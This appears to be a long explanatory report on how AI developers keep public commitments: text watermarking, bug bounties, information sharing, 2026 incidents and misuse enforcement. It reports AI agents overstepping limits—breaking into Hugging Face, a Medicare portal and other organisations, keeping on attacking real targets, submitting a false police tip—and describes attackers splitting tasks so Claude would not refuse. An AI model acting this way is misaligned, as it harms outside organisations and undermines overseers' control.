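Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". If the model gives each word a probability of 0.5, *c* is 0.5 and the winner scores 1 with probability 0.625.

Unmarked text averages 0.5, but the scores of short passages can vary by chance. Over *n* tokens, the standard deviation of the average is 0.5/√*n*. For 256 tokens, that is about 0.031, so an average of 0.625 is four standard deviations above 0.5. Only about one in 30,000 unmarked passages of that length would score that high. Marked passages vary by chance too, and about half of those with 256 tokens would score below 0.625. Catching most of them requires longer passages or a lower threshold.

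The tournament also leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. Suppose "overcast" has probability *p*. Both candidates are "overcast" with probability *p*², in which case it must win. Exactly one is "overcast" with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), in which case it wins half the time. So "overcast" wins with probability *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the general theorem, which holds for any number of such rounds.

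SynthID Text uses many rounds, so each token provides many scores. Later rounds add less evidence because the surviving candidates are more alike, leaving fewer real choices between them. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that the detector can allow for this by giving later rounds less weight. According to *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026), the decline is unavoidable for every watermark that stacks rounds in this way without distorting the model's probabilities.

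### Predictable text and rewording

The formula also shows why predictable text is so hard to mark. Reaching four standard deviations takes 64/(1 − *c*)² tokens, and that number grows very quickly as the next token becomes easier to predict.

| Chance that both draws are the same token | Average score of marked text | Tokens needed for four standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 256 |
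| 0.8 | 0.55 | 1,600 |
| 0.9 | 0.525 | 6,400 |
| 1 | 0.5 | No length is enough |

The last row applies to the word that follows "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Only "Mathematica" is right, so both draws produce it and the watermark can't affect the choice. Mathematics, recipes and much computer code also leave little choice of words, which makes them hard to watermark. If a person asks a chatbot only to correct an essay's grammar, nearly all the words remain the person's own, and there may be too few corrections for the watermark to be detected.

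Rewording weakens the signal because each token's score also depends on the tokens just before it. If an editor replaces one word, the detector computes the wrong scores for that word and the next few. For example, if a score depends on a token and the four before it, a token keeps its original score only when all five are unchanged. If an editor replaces a tenth of the tokens at random, about 59% of tokens keep their original scores (0.9⁵). If the editor replaces a quarter, about 24% do.

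OpenAI found a similarly steep decline in detection when it tested its text watermark, textGrain. According to Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch*, the detection rate fell from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced a tenth of the words, and to 17% when they replaced a quarter. Translating a text or having another model rewrite it changes far more of the wording. Text watermarks are therefore much better at catching people who paste a chatbot's answer unchanged than people trying to hide its origin.

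Anthropic says text is arguably no longer AI-generated once someone has replaced every word. That is reasonable if the person rewrote it themselves, but much less so if they had another chatbot do it.

Detectors can also flag human writing as AI-made. *TextSeal* (2026) tests SynthID Text by counting standard deviations instead of using Google's trained detector, partly because a false positive in a legal setting could amount to a wrongful accusation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a university that checked 10,000 human-written essays would wrongly flag about 100.

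### Google released its text watermark and OpenAI held its back

Google announced in May 2024 that it was bringing its text watermark to its products (Google DeepMind, *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID*, 2024). In October it published the method in *Nature* and released the code. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind said other developers could now use the watermark to detect text from their own models (AIwire, 2024).

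Google also tested whether the watermark made answers worse. It used a watermarked model for part of the traffic to its Gemini chatbot and compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the unwatermarked model. It found no statistically significant difference, according to Anthropic. These ratings are a crude measure of quality, but human raters in a controlled study also found no difference when they compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side.

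By then OpenAI had its own text watermark. In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had debated the project for about two years and that the tool had been ready for about a year. One person told the newspaper that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button", as quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. OpenAI confirmed the tool's existence in an update to a blog post.

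The tool was 99.9% effective, according to internal documents reported by Gizmodo. *OpenAI’s unreleased ChatGPT detector* adds the condition that ChatGPT must have written enough new text. OpenAI's earlier detector, released in January 2023, performed far worse. It looked for typical features of AI writing instead of an embedded signal, and it recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, according to Digital Trends.

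OpenAI's surveys had mixed results. One that it commissioned in April 2023 found that people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one, according to the Wall Street Journal (quoted in Willison, 2024). But almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the service less if OpenAI introduced watermarking, according to Search Engine Journal. Digital Trends reports that 69% of users expected false accusations of cheating.

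OpenAI gave other reasons in public. It said the watermark worked well after local changes such as paraphrasing, but not after translation or rewriting by another model. It worried that the tool could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing aid, according to BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool that can reveal whether text has been*. It also thought metadata might be a more promising approach.

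The concern about non-native speakers is serious because a teacher who receives a positive result can't tell whether a student cheated or used ChatGPT to polish awkward sentences. The concern about rewriting explains less of OpenAI's decision, since Google released a watermark with the same weakness. The survey suggests a commercial reason, but it doesn't show how much that reason mattered to OpenAI's executives.

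### OpenAI's text watermark in Europe

On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it was extending its content marking to text in the EU to comply with the AI Act. OpenAI says ChatGPT's text there now carries the textGrain watermark. Elsewhere the watermark is off by default, but business customers using OpenAI's API can turn it on for selected models.

Anthropic instead responded to the same law by adopting a version of Google's method and applying it worldwide. It said it did not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region. Because Google had released its method openly, Anthropic did not have to invent its own.

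OpenAI says it built textGrain to control the balance between a detectable signal and variety among the answers to one prompt. Some watermarks can make a model give the same answer to a prompt every time, because the key determines every choice. textGrain's "entropy budget" limits how much of the model's randomness the watermark may use up. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026), an outside analysis, found that this limit weakens the signal. In OpenAI's own tests, textGrain's detection rate for marked text was similar to or higher than SynthID Text's.

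OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token passages, according to Cybernews. In a test of the EU's 24 official languages, with a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rate ranged from 69.0% in Spanish to 42.2% in Romanian before OpenAI strengthened the watermark for languages with lower detection rates. The tool that OpenAI released is therefore unlikely to be 99.9% accurate.

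OpenAI produced all of these figures itself. It allows only approved researchers and similar institutions to use its text detector, and early partners include researchers at Cornell University and ETH Zurich. Anthropic says its detector is in private preview for regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and other eligible organisations. Restricting access makes it harder to misuse a result or practise removing the mark, but it also prevents the public from checking whether the companies mark their text at all.

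### Marks on images, audio and video

Most large developers have adopted the same standard for provenance data, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The tool that makes a file attaches a cryptographically signed note, called a Content Credential, that records the file's origin and history. The signature lets others detect tampering. Camera makers and news organisations also use the standard, so a credential doesn't necessarily mean AI was involved.

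Provenance data can hold detailed information, but it is easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and converting or uploading a file can remove it. SynthID marks an image by changing its pixels, so the watermark can survive a screenshot, though heavy cropping or compression may destroy it. A watermark holds much less information than provenance data, and developers increasingly use both.

OpenAI began adding C2PA data to DALL·E 3 images in 2024, and later to output from ChatGPT's image generator and its video tool, Sora, which it has since discontinued. Sora also had visible watermarks, and OpenAI's voice-copying tool, Voice Engine, had an audio watermark. In May 2026 OpenAI added SynthID watermarks to images and opened a public website for checking them (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). On 31 July it extended both the watermark and the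 checking tool to audio.

Google uses SynthID for text, images, audio and video. By August 2026 Meta was also applying C2PA data to AI-made media, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic attaches C2PA data to supported image files that Claude produces.

The White House promise asks for robust marks, but robustness is harder to judge. For about two years, OpenAI relied mainly on C2PA provenance data for its images, and it acknowledges that this data can disappear in everyday use. OpenAI met the letter of the promise, which allows provenance data alone. Still, a person who saw a screenshot of a DALL·E 3 image on social media would have had no mark to check.

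OpenAI lists the changes that can destroy a mark but doesn't say how often each one does. Outsiders could measure this for images and audio by generating several hundred files, cropping, compressing and reposting them as ordinary users do, and uploading the results to OpenAI's free checking site. They would learn much less by checking files of unknown origin, because a file with no detected mark could come from a camera, from another company's model, or from an OpenAI model whose mark someone has removed.

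### What the law now requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems new to the market. Older systems had until 2 December 2026 under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

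The transparency code that OpenAI supported gives companies one way to comply with Article 50. About 190 organisations have signed it, including Anthropic. Signing is voluntary, but a company that uses its own approach must be able to show that it complies, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). The code requires watermarks only in text of 200 tokens or more, about 150 words in English, and exempts code snippets. Short passages and computer code provide too little signal for watermarking. Providers must also forbid users to remove the marks, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*.

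California's AI transparency rules took effect in the same week of August 2026 as the EU's, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

The EU duty goes further than the White House promise because it covers text and has a deadline and fines. It also makes it hard to tell whether companies would have kept a voluntary promise to mark text. OpenAI had a working tool for more than three years before it began marking ChatGPT's text by default, two months before the deadline for older systems.

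### The tally

| Promise | Occasions | Kept | Partly kept | Broken | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on AI-made images (OpenAI, Google and Meta, as White House signatories) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A tool for checking the company's own images (OpenAI) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Marks on text under the EU transparency code (OpenAI and Anthropic) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first row counts each company once, because a company that marks its images usually marks every image a product makes. It records only whether companies use marks, not how many marks survive. Watermarking also scored highest in Wang and colleagues' count, even without the points companies received by default.

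OpenAI's promise of a checking tool counts as partly kept because the public version arrived almost three years later. In 2024 OpenAI offered only a research preview of a different image detector. Under a more generous standard, the promise could count as kept, since it had no deadline and anyone with C2PA software could already read the provenance data.

The public cannot verify that companies have kept their promises to watermark text. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it would add the watermark to its older models over the following months, but only people with access to its detector can check whether it did so by 2 December. The researchers who already have access to OpenAI's detector could show whether ChatGPT's text is watermarked if they publish what they find.

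The unreleased text watermark of 2024 does not appear in the table, because OpenAI had not promised to mark text at that time.

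## Sharing information and accepting vulnerability reports

Two of the White House promises are to reward outsiders who report flaws and to share information about risks. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, this information includes dangerous or emergent capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Neither promise has a deadline.

### From discovery to fix

Security reports about ordinary software follow an established process. A researcher finds a flaw, writes down the steps that reproduce it, and sends them to the company directly or through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. The company reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and fixes it. If the company runs a bug bounty, it also pays the researcher. The researcher usually waits to publish until a fix is ready or an agreed period, often 90 days, has passed.

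OpenAI used this route itself in July 2026, after its agents broke into Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own network to store software packages. Responders found the break-in on 5 July and reported the flaw to JFrog the next day, according to OpenAI's technical report.

Flaws in how a model behaves fit this route less well. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat one word forever, would eventually output text it had memorised in training, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on 28 November, 90 days later. A company can block that request, but the model still contains the memorised text and another request may bring it out. The same attack may work on a rival's model, but the rival never receives the report.

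### What the bounties cover

Outsiders can easily check whether a developer has a bounty, but which flaws it covers matters more. In July 2024 Transformer reported that OpenAI's bounty excluded issues with its models. Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its refusals. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the labs' safety work, told Transformer that the promise was so vague that even a bounty with such gaps arguably complied. The White House text gives "unsafe behaviors" as an example of a weakness worth reporting but doesn't require every bounty to cover them.

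Several companies have since widened their programmes. They revise the terms often, so the table dates them where it can.

| Developer | Ordinary security flaws | Jailbreaks and dangerous behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $100,000 (March 2025) | Up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks on biology, in limited campaigns; a standing bounty for abuse such as hijacked agents (March 2026) |
| Anthropic | Reports through HackerOne | Up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks on weapons topics (May 2025) |
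| Google | Up to $30,000 for flaws in AI products (October 2025) | Excluded; users report them inside the product |
| Meta | Long-running bounty that includes its AI products | Leaks of private training data |
| xAI | Bounty through HackerOne | No reward publicised |

OpenAI and Google have both defended excluding ordinary jailbreaks from their bug bounties. When OpenAI opened its bounty in 2023, it said that model safety problems are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly, and Google made a similar argument in 2025. This is a reasonable case against paying for every rude or dangerous answer, since a company would be overwhelmed by reports it could not act on individually.

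This argument is weaker as a reason not to pay for reports of the worst failures. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions, so a company can write the questions in advance and test a claimed jailbreak on them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both paid for reports checked this way, which suggests that Google could too.

### Legal safe harbour

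A researcher who tests a model for dangerous answers often has to break the developer's terms of service. The company could close the researcher's account, sue, or argue that the testing was unauthorised access under a law such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Legal safe harbour is a company's written promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. The promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies whose systems the researcher accesses.

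Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that rules meant to stop misuse also discouraged honest safety research, because researchers feared suspension or legal reprisal. Some companies offered safe harbour but kept sole discretion over who had acted in good faith. That discretion removes much of the protection's value, since researchers learn whether they are covered only after testing.

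Longpre and his co-authors asked for two separate guarantees, one against legal action and one against losing access. Legal protection alone does little for a researcher whose account the company closes halfway through a study. They suggested that companies could let universities or other independent bodies vet researchers, or offer a fair appeal after a suspension, to stop people who want to misuse a model from claiming the same protection. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

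*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a second paper from Longpre, Klyman and others, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover model behaviour, and a centre that would pass each report to every company affected by the flaw. The centre would solve the problem with the repeated-word attack, where one developer was warned and the others had to wait for publication.

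Progress since then has been patchy. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for this kind of research. In January 2026 HackerOne published a safe-harbour statement for AI research, but it helps only with the HackerOne customers that adopt it. Bounties offer some protection because participants have permission to attack the model, though a researcher who studies something outside the bounty's scope can still lose an account.

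### Joining a forum and sharing through it

Membership lists show which companies have joined an information-sharing forum, but outsiders can't easily check whether those companies share anything useful, because publishing the most useful reports would reveal weaknesses that attackers could exploit. A company could attend every meeting and share only information it was about to publish.

The main channel for sharing information is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI is not a member. All six members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers flaws in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to break into models; and "capabilities of concern", such as an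 ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reports that the agreement lets recipients use shared information only for safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, building tests or detecting attacks. The members compete, so a company that reveals a weakness needs some assurance that rivals won't use the information to improve their products or embarrass it. The Forum also argues that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties, so it wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory incident reports.

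Most evidence that members use the channel comes from the Forum itself. Even before the agreement, it had helped alert researchers at other companies to jailbreaks that Anthropic published and to OpenAI's reports on malicious users. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member companies, but it doesn't say how many reports members shared or identify any flaw that was fixed as a result. A participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* complained that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders also can't see whether or how the Forum enforces it.

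In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began pooling methods for detecting distillation by Chinese developers, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, a post on vendor risk that cites Bloomberg. This is real cooperation between rivals, but all three had a commercial reason to stop others from copying their models. It is weaker evidence that a company would warn its competitors of a danger that reflected badly on itself.

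The Forum has made less progress on sharing information with governments. Its founding mandate of July 2023 included sharing with governments, but the agreement covers only member companies, and in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to include government partners. Some companies share directly with governments, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with the British and American institutes that test their models.

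The Forum could make the promise easier to check without revealing secrets by publishing how many reports each member submitted in each category, how long the member took to submit them, and how many led to a fix. Those figures wouldn't prove that a company had shared its most embarrassing findings, but they would show if it had submitted nothing in a year.

### Six incidents in 2026

In 2026 several developers found that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems or sent them false information, mostly during tests. Governments and other companies needed to know about each incident, but those affected needed to know first.

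| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Those affected told | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent in the Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September by the prime minister |
| Claude models at three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (one not yet reached) | 30 July |
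| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | After 8 October by the police |
| Gemini at three companies | May | Not public | Not public | 18 September |
| Meta's Muse at one company | Not public | Not public | Not public | 5 August |

The time a developer takes to tell those affected after it notices an event is much better evidence of whether it shares what it knows than the time it took to notice, which measures how well it monitors its models.

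OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to discover on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. They told Hugging Face that day, and OpenAI (2026) published a first account on 21 July.

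Tom's Hardware put the delay at ten days, counting from the weekend of the attack. Counting from the day OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, OpenAI told Hugging Face in less than a day and the public in about a day. The first disclosure was incomplete, and other AI executives demanded more detail that week, according to Fortune (2026). On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline accurate to the minute, alongside an independent review by METR and Redwood Research. This account is unusually full, although the headline of Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, advertised a list of what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

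OpenAI's technical report is also the best evidence against the company. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using Artifactory as a message board and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

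This was the sort of warning sign that the Forum had recommended sharing. In its May brief, published two weeks before the agents were seen online, the Forum said that voluntary channels suited "precursor events" too minor for a formal incident report. It isn't public whether OpenAI told the other members. Anthropic began searching its own tests for similar behaviour on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and says it did so in response. If OpenAI did send a private warning in May or June, it apparently didn't prompt Anthropic to start this search.

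On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI did not write to Services Australia, the government agency that runs the website, until 10 September, at least 29 days after recording the incident.

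OpenAI then sent the email to an inbox meant for tips from the public, and described what its model had done as the discovery of a "security vulnerability". Nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. A stranger who finds a flaw has few other ways to report it, but OpenAI, whose own agent had broken into a government system, could have telephoned or contacted the Australian authorities it already dealt with.

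The Australian government also added delays, since the prime minister's office learned of the breach only nine days after OpenAI's email. Anthony Albanese made the breach public in New York, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported on 24 September, Australian time. He told Sam Altman of his "extreme concern", especially at the time OpenAI took to notify the authorities, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. OpenAI said it had notified affected organisations and was giving them technical support. Its email came late but offered a briefing and evidence. Neither OpenAI nor the government has found that the agent reached patient records.

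Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. By 24 July it had found the three break-ins, all of which began in tests from Irregular, an outside company that builds cybersecurity evaluations. Three days later Anthropic notified Irregular and contacted the three affected organisations, and on 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Anthropic's disclosure is the strongest example in the group. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything, so it might well have been able to keep the incidents quiet. It also published unflattering details. Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, and a malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded ran on 15 systems. Anthropic's monitoring was much less impressive, since it found the earliest incident, from April, only after OpenAI's announcement prompted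 it to search.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder during an automated test in which it interacted with randomly chosen websites. It filled in a form and claimed to have seen someone matching a description. Anthropic took 72 days to find the submission and another nine to tell the Philadelphia police. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. The tip never reached investigators because a spam filter caught it.

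Anthropic's agents had also sent 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website, according to Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police*. Officials never processed them.

The record is much thinner for Google and Meta. Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google published this only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. It may have told the three companies months earlier, in which case those who most needed the information had it. If it hadn't, the delay was worse than OpenAI's in Australia.

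Meta announced its case on 5 August and blamed a misconfigured test conducted by Irregular, the company also involved in Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic had notified Irregular nine days earlier. That warning may have helped Meta find the problem, but the dates alone don't prove it.

### How quickly is quickly enough

The promise sets no deadline, so judging whether a developer was late requires an outside standard. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Its definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so these six incidents may fall outside it, but 15 days is still a reasonable standard for telling those affected. OpenAI met it in the Hugging Face case and Anthropic met it both times, but OpenAI missed it by at least two weeks in Australia.

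The European rules may have gaps as well. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's reporting duties may not cover the model that carried out most of that attack, because OpenAI used it only for internal research.

### The tally

| Promise | Occasions | Kept | Partly kept | Broken | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bounty that covers AI systems (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
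| Joining a forum for sharing risk information (the same four) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharing useful information through the forum (the same four) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Telling organisations that a model had broken into their systems | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The first row uses the loose wording of the White House promise. If the promise had required rewards for reporting jailbreaks, only OpenAI and Anthropic would have kept it.

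The last row treats telling the victims as part of the promise to share risk information with companies and governments, which is a fair reading but not the only one. It leaves out the police tip because Haiku 4.5 was not Anthropic's most capable model and so fell outside the promise. The Medicare case counts as partly kept because OpenAI told the agency and gave evidence, but did so late. A stricter coder could call it broken. The three organisations in Anthropic's case count as one occasion, and as kept, although Anthropic was still trying to reach one of them when it published.

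The row can include only incidents that somebody made public, so it probably makes the companies' record look better than it is. In September, the research group Transluce described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. The tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, so nobody can say which developer should have given a warning.

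## Enforcing limits on how models are used

Developers limit the use of their models in two ways. They set rules for customers in an acceptable-use policy, which they must enforce to keep their word. They also rule out certain kinds of business, above all military and surveillance work, and keep that commitment by turning the business down even when a powerful customer wants it. Outsiders see very little of the everyday enforcement, but they usually find out when a company changes its position on military work.

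### How developers enforce their rules

Developers use software called classifiers to scan requests and answers for signs of prohibited use, and they get tips from security firms, governments and other developers. Investigators then look for related accounts, because a serious attacker rarely uses only one. Developers can block single answers or ban the accounts. In serious cases they also warn the victims, pass evidence to the authorities, and use what they learned to improve their classifiers.

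Stricter enforcement also blocks legitimate users. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic then worked with the CDC and its suppliers to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

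### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the best-known account of such a case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected suspicious activity, which it later attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

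The attackers chose the targets, and Anthropic estimated that its programming tool, Claude Code, did 80 to 90% of the work. The attackers claimed to be a security firm testing its clients' defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude mapped the targets' networks, searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, and tried stolen passwords on other systems, though it made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work. The attackers stepped in at only four to six points in each attack, mostly to approve the next stage.

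Before Anthropic stopped the campaign, the attackers had broken into a small number of their targets, collected passwords and copied internal data. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It also notified the affected organisations, shared its findings with government agencies and added new classifiers, as The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports.

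Anthropic responded to the misuse as a developer should, but its safeguards had failed to detect an attack whose individual steps looked harmless. Anthropic calls those safeguards "generally effective", and a single case isn't enough to confirm or refute that. Several security researchers complained that the company had published no technical evidence, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would let others check its account.

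### What the threat reports contain

OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on the misuse they have stopped. The table lists the main ones from 2025 and 2026.

| Report | Cases | State-linked activity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | 10 | Operations probably run from China, Russia and Iran |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Several | Job fraud by North Koreans |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | More than 40 networks since February 2024 | Accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies |
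| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1 | GTG-1002 |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Several | A person linked to Chinese law enforcement |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | At least 38 groups | Espionage linked to Russia, and other cases tied to China, Iran and Yemen |

The figure of 38 is a rough minimum. Malpedia, a public malware database, tags the September 2026 report with 37 of Anthropic's threat-group labels but leaves out GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group that Anthropic describes at length. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists the countries involved.

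GTG-20006 also did considerable damage before Anthropic shut it down. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many connected to Ukraine. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 identity records from a government agency in North Africa. When security products detected its malware, AI agents rewrote the code until it went undetected.

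This account is easier to check than the GTG-1002 account because Anthropic named the malware, and Microsoft had independently described the group's method of attacking hotel Wi-Fi users two months earlier.

Another case in the same report shows a limit of account bans. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took an organisation's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Banning the account in such a case blocks the victim of the theft, and the thieves can switch to another stolen key.

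### Why bans don't give a rate

The number of accounts a developer bans shows how much enforcement it does, but not what share of misuse it catches. A thousand bans could mean that it caught 90% of about 1,100 offenders or 1% of 100,000. If bans double the next year, offenders may have become more common or detection may have improved. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how many offenders there were.

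Most bans are for routine violations. Anthropic reported banning about 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, while its threat reports describe a few dozen cases. The company says it chose the September 2026 cases because they were the most notable and novel, so they are not a representative sample.

Developers could estimate the missing detection rate by letting outside testers run accounts that imitate known attackers. If a developer caught 30 of 50 such accounts, outsiders would have an estimated detection rate of 60% for that kind of misuse. Real attackers may behave less predictably than testers, so the true rate would probably be lower, but the estimate would still be much more informative than a count of bans.

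Banning a user may not stop the harm. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that ChatGPT had refused to help a user plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The user, who had links to Chinese law enforcement, later asked ChatGPT to edit a progress report that suggested the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. OpenAI followed its own rules by banning the account, but the campaign didn't depend on ChatGPT.

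### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes its model weights loses nearly all of these powers, just as it would if someone stole the weights. The licence may still forbid certain uses, but the developer has to learn of a violation some other way and then sue the user.

A licence does little to stop a foreign military from using a model. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbade military use, yet Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on an older version. Meta said the use was unauthorised and against its policy, but it could not withdraw the model.

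### How companies changed their limits on military work

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, when it removed those words. It kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. The company said some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. In December 2024 it agreed to work with the defence company Anduril on anti-drone systems, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

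Google had made a more explicit promise in 2018. After employees protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, it pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It deleted both pledges on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on national security.

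Meta made an exception to the Llama licence in November 2024, days after the report about the Chinese chatbot, to let US defence agencies and their contractors use the models. It later announced that it would work with Anduril to develop headsets for soldiers.

Anthropic also loosened its rules. In June 2024 it began letting some government customers use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, and that November it announced a partnership with the data analysis company Palantir to supply Claude to defence and intelligence agencies. By January 2026, its policy for the Pentagon also allowed offensive cyber operations. Throughout, Anthropic prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human supervision.

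### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic had become an important military supplier by then. In July 2025 it received a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and for a time it was the only company among its peers approved for classified military systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

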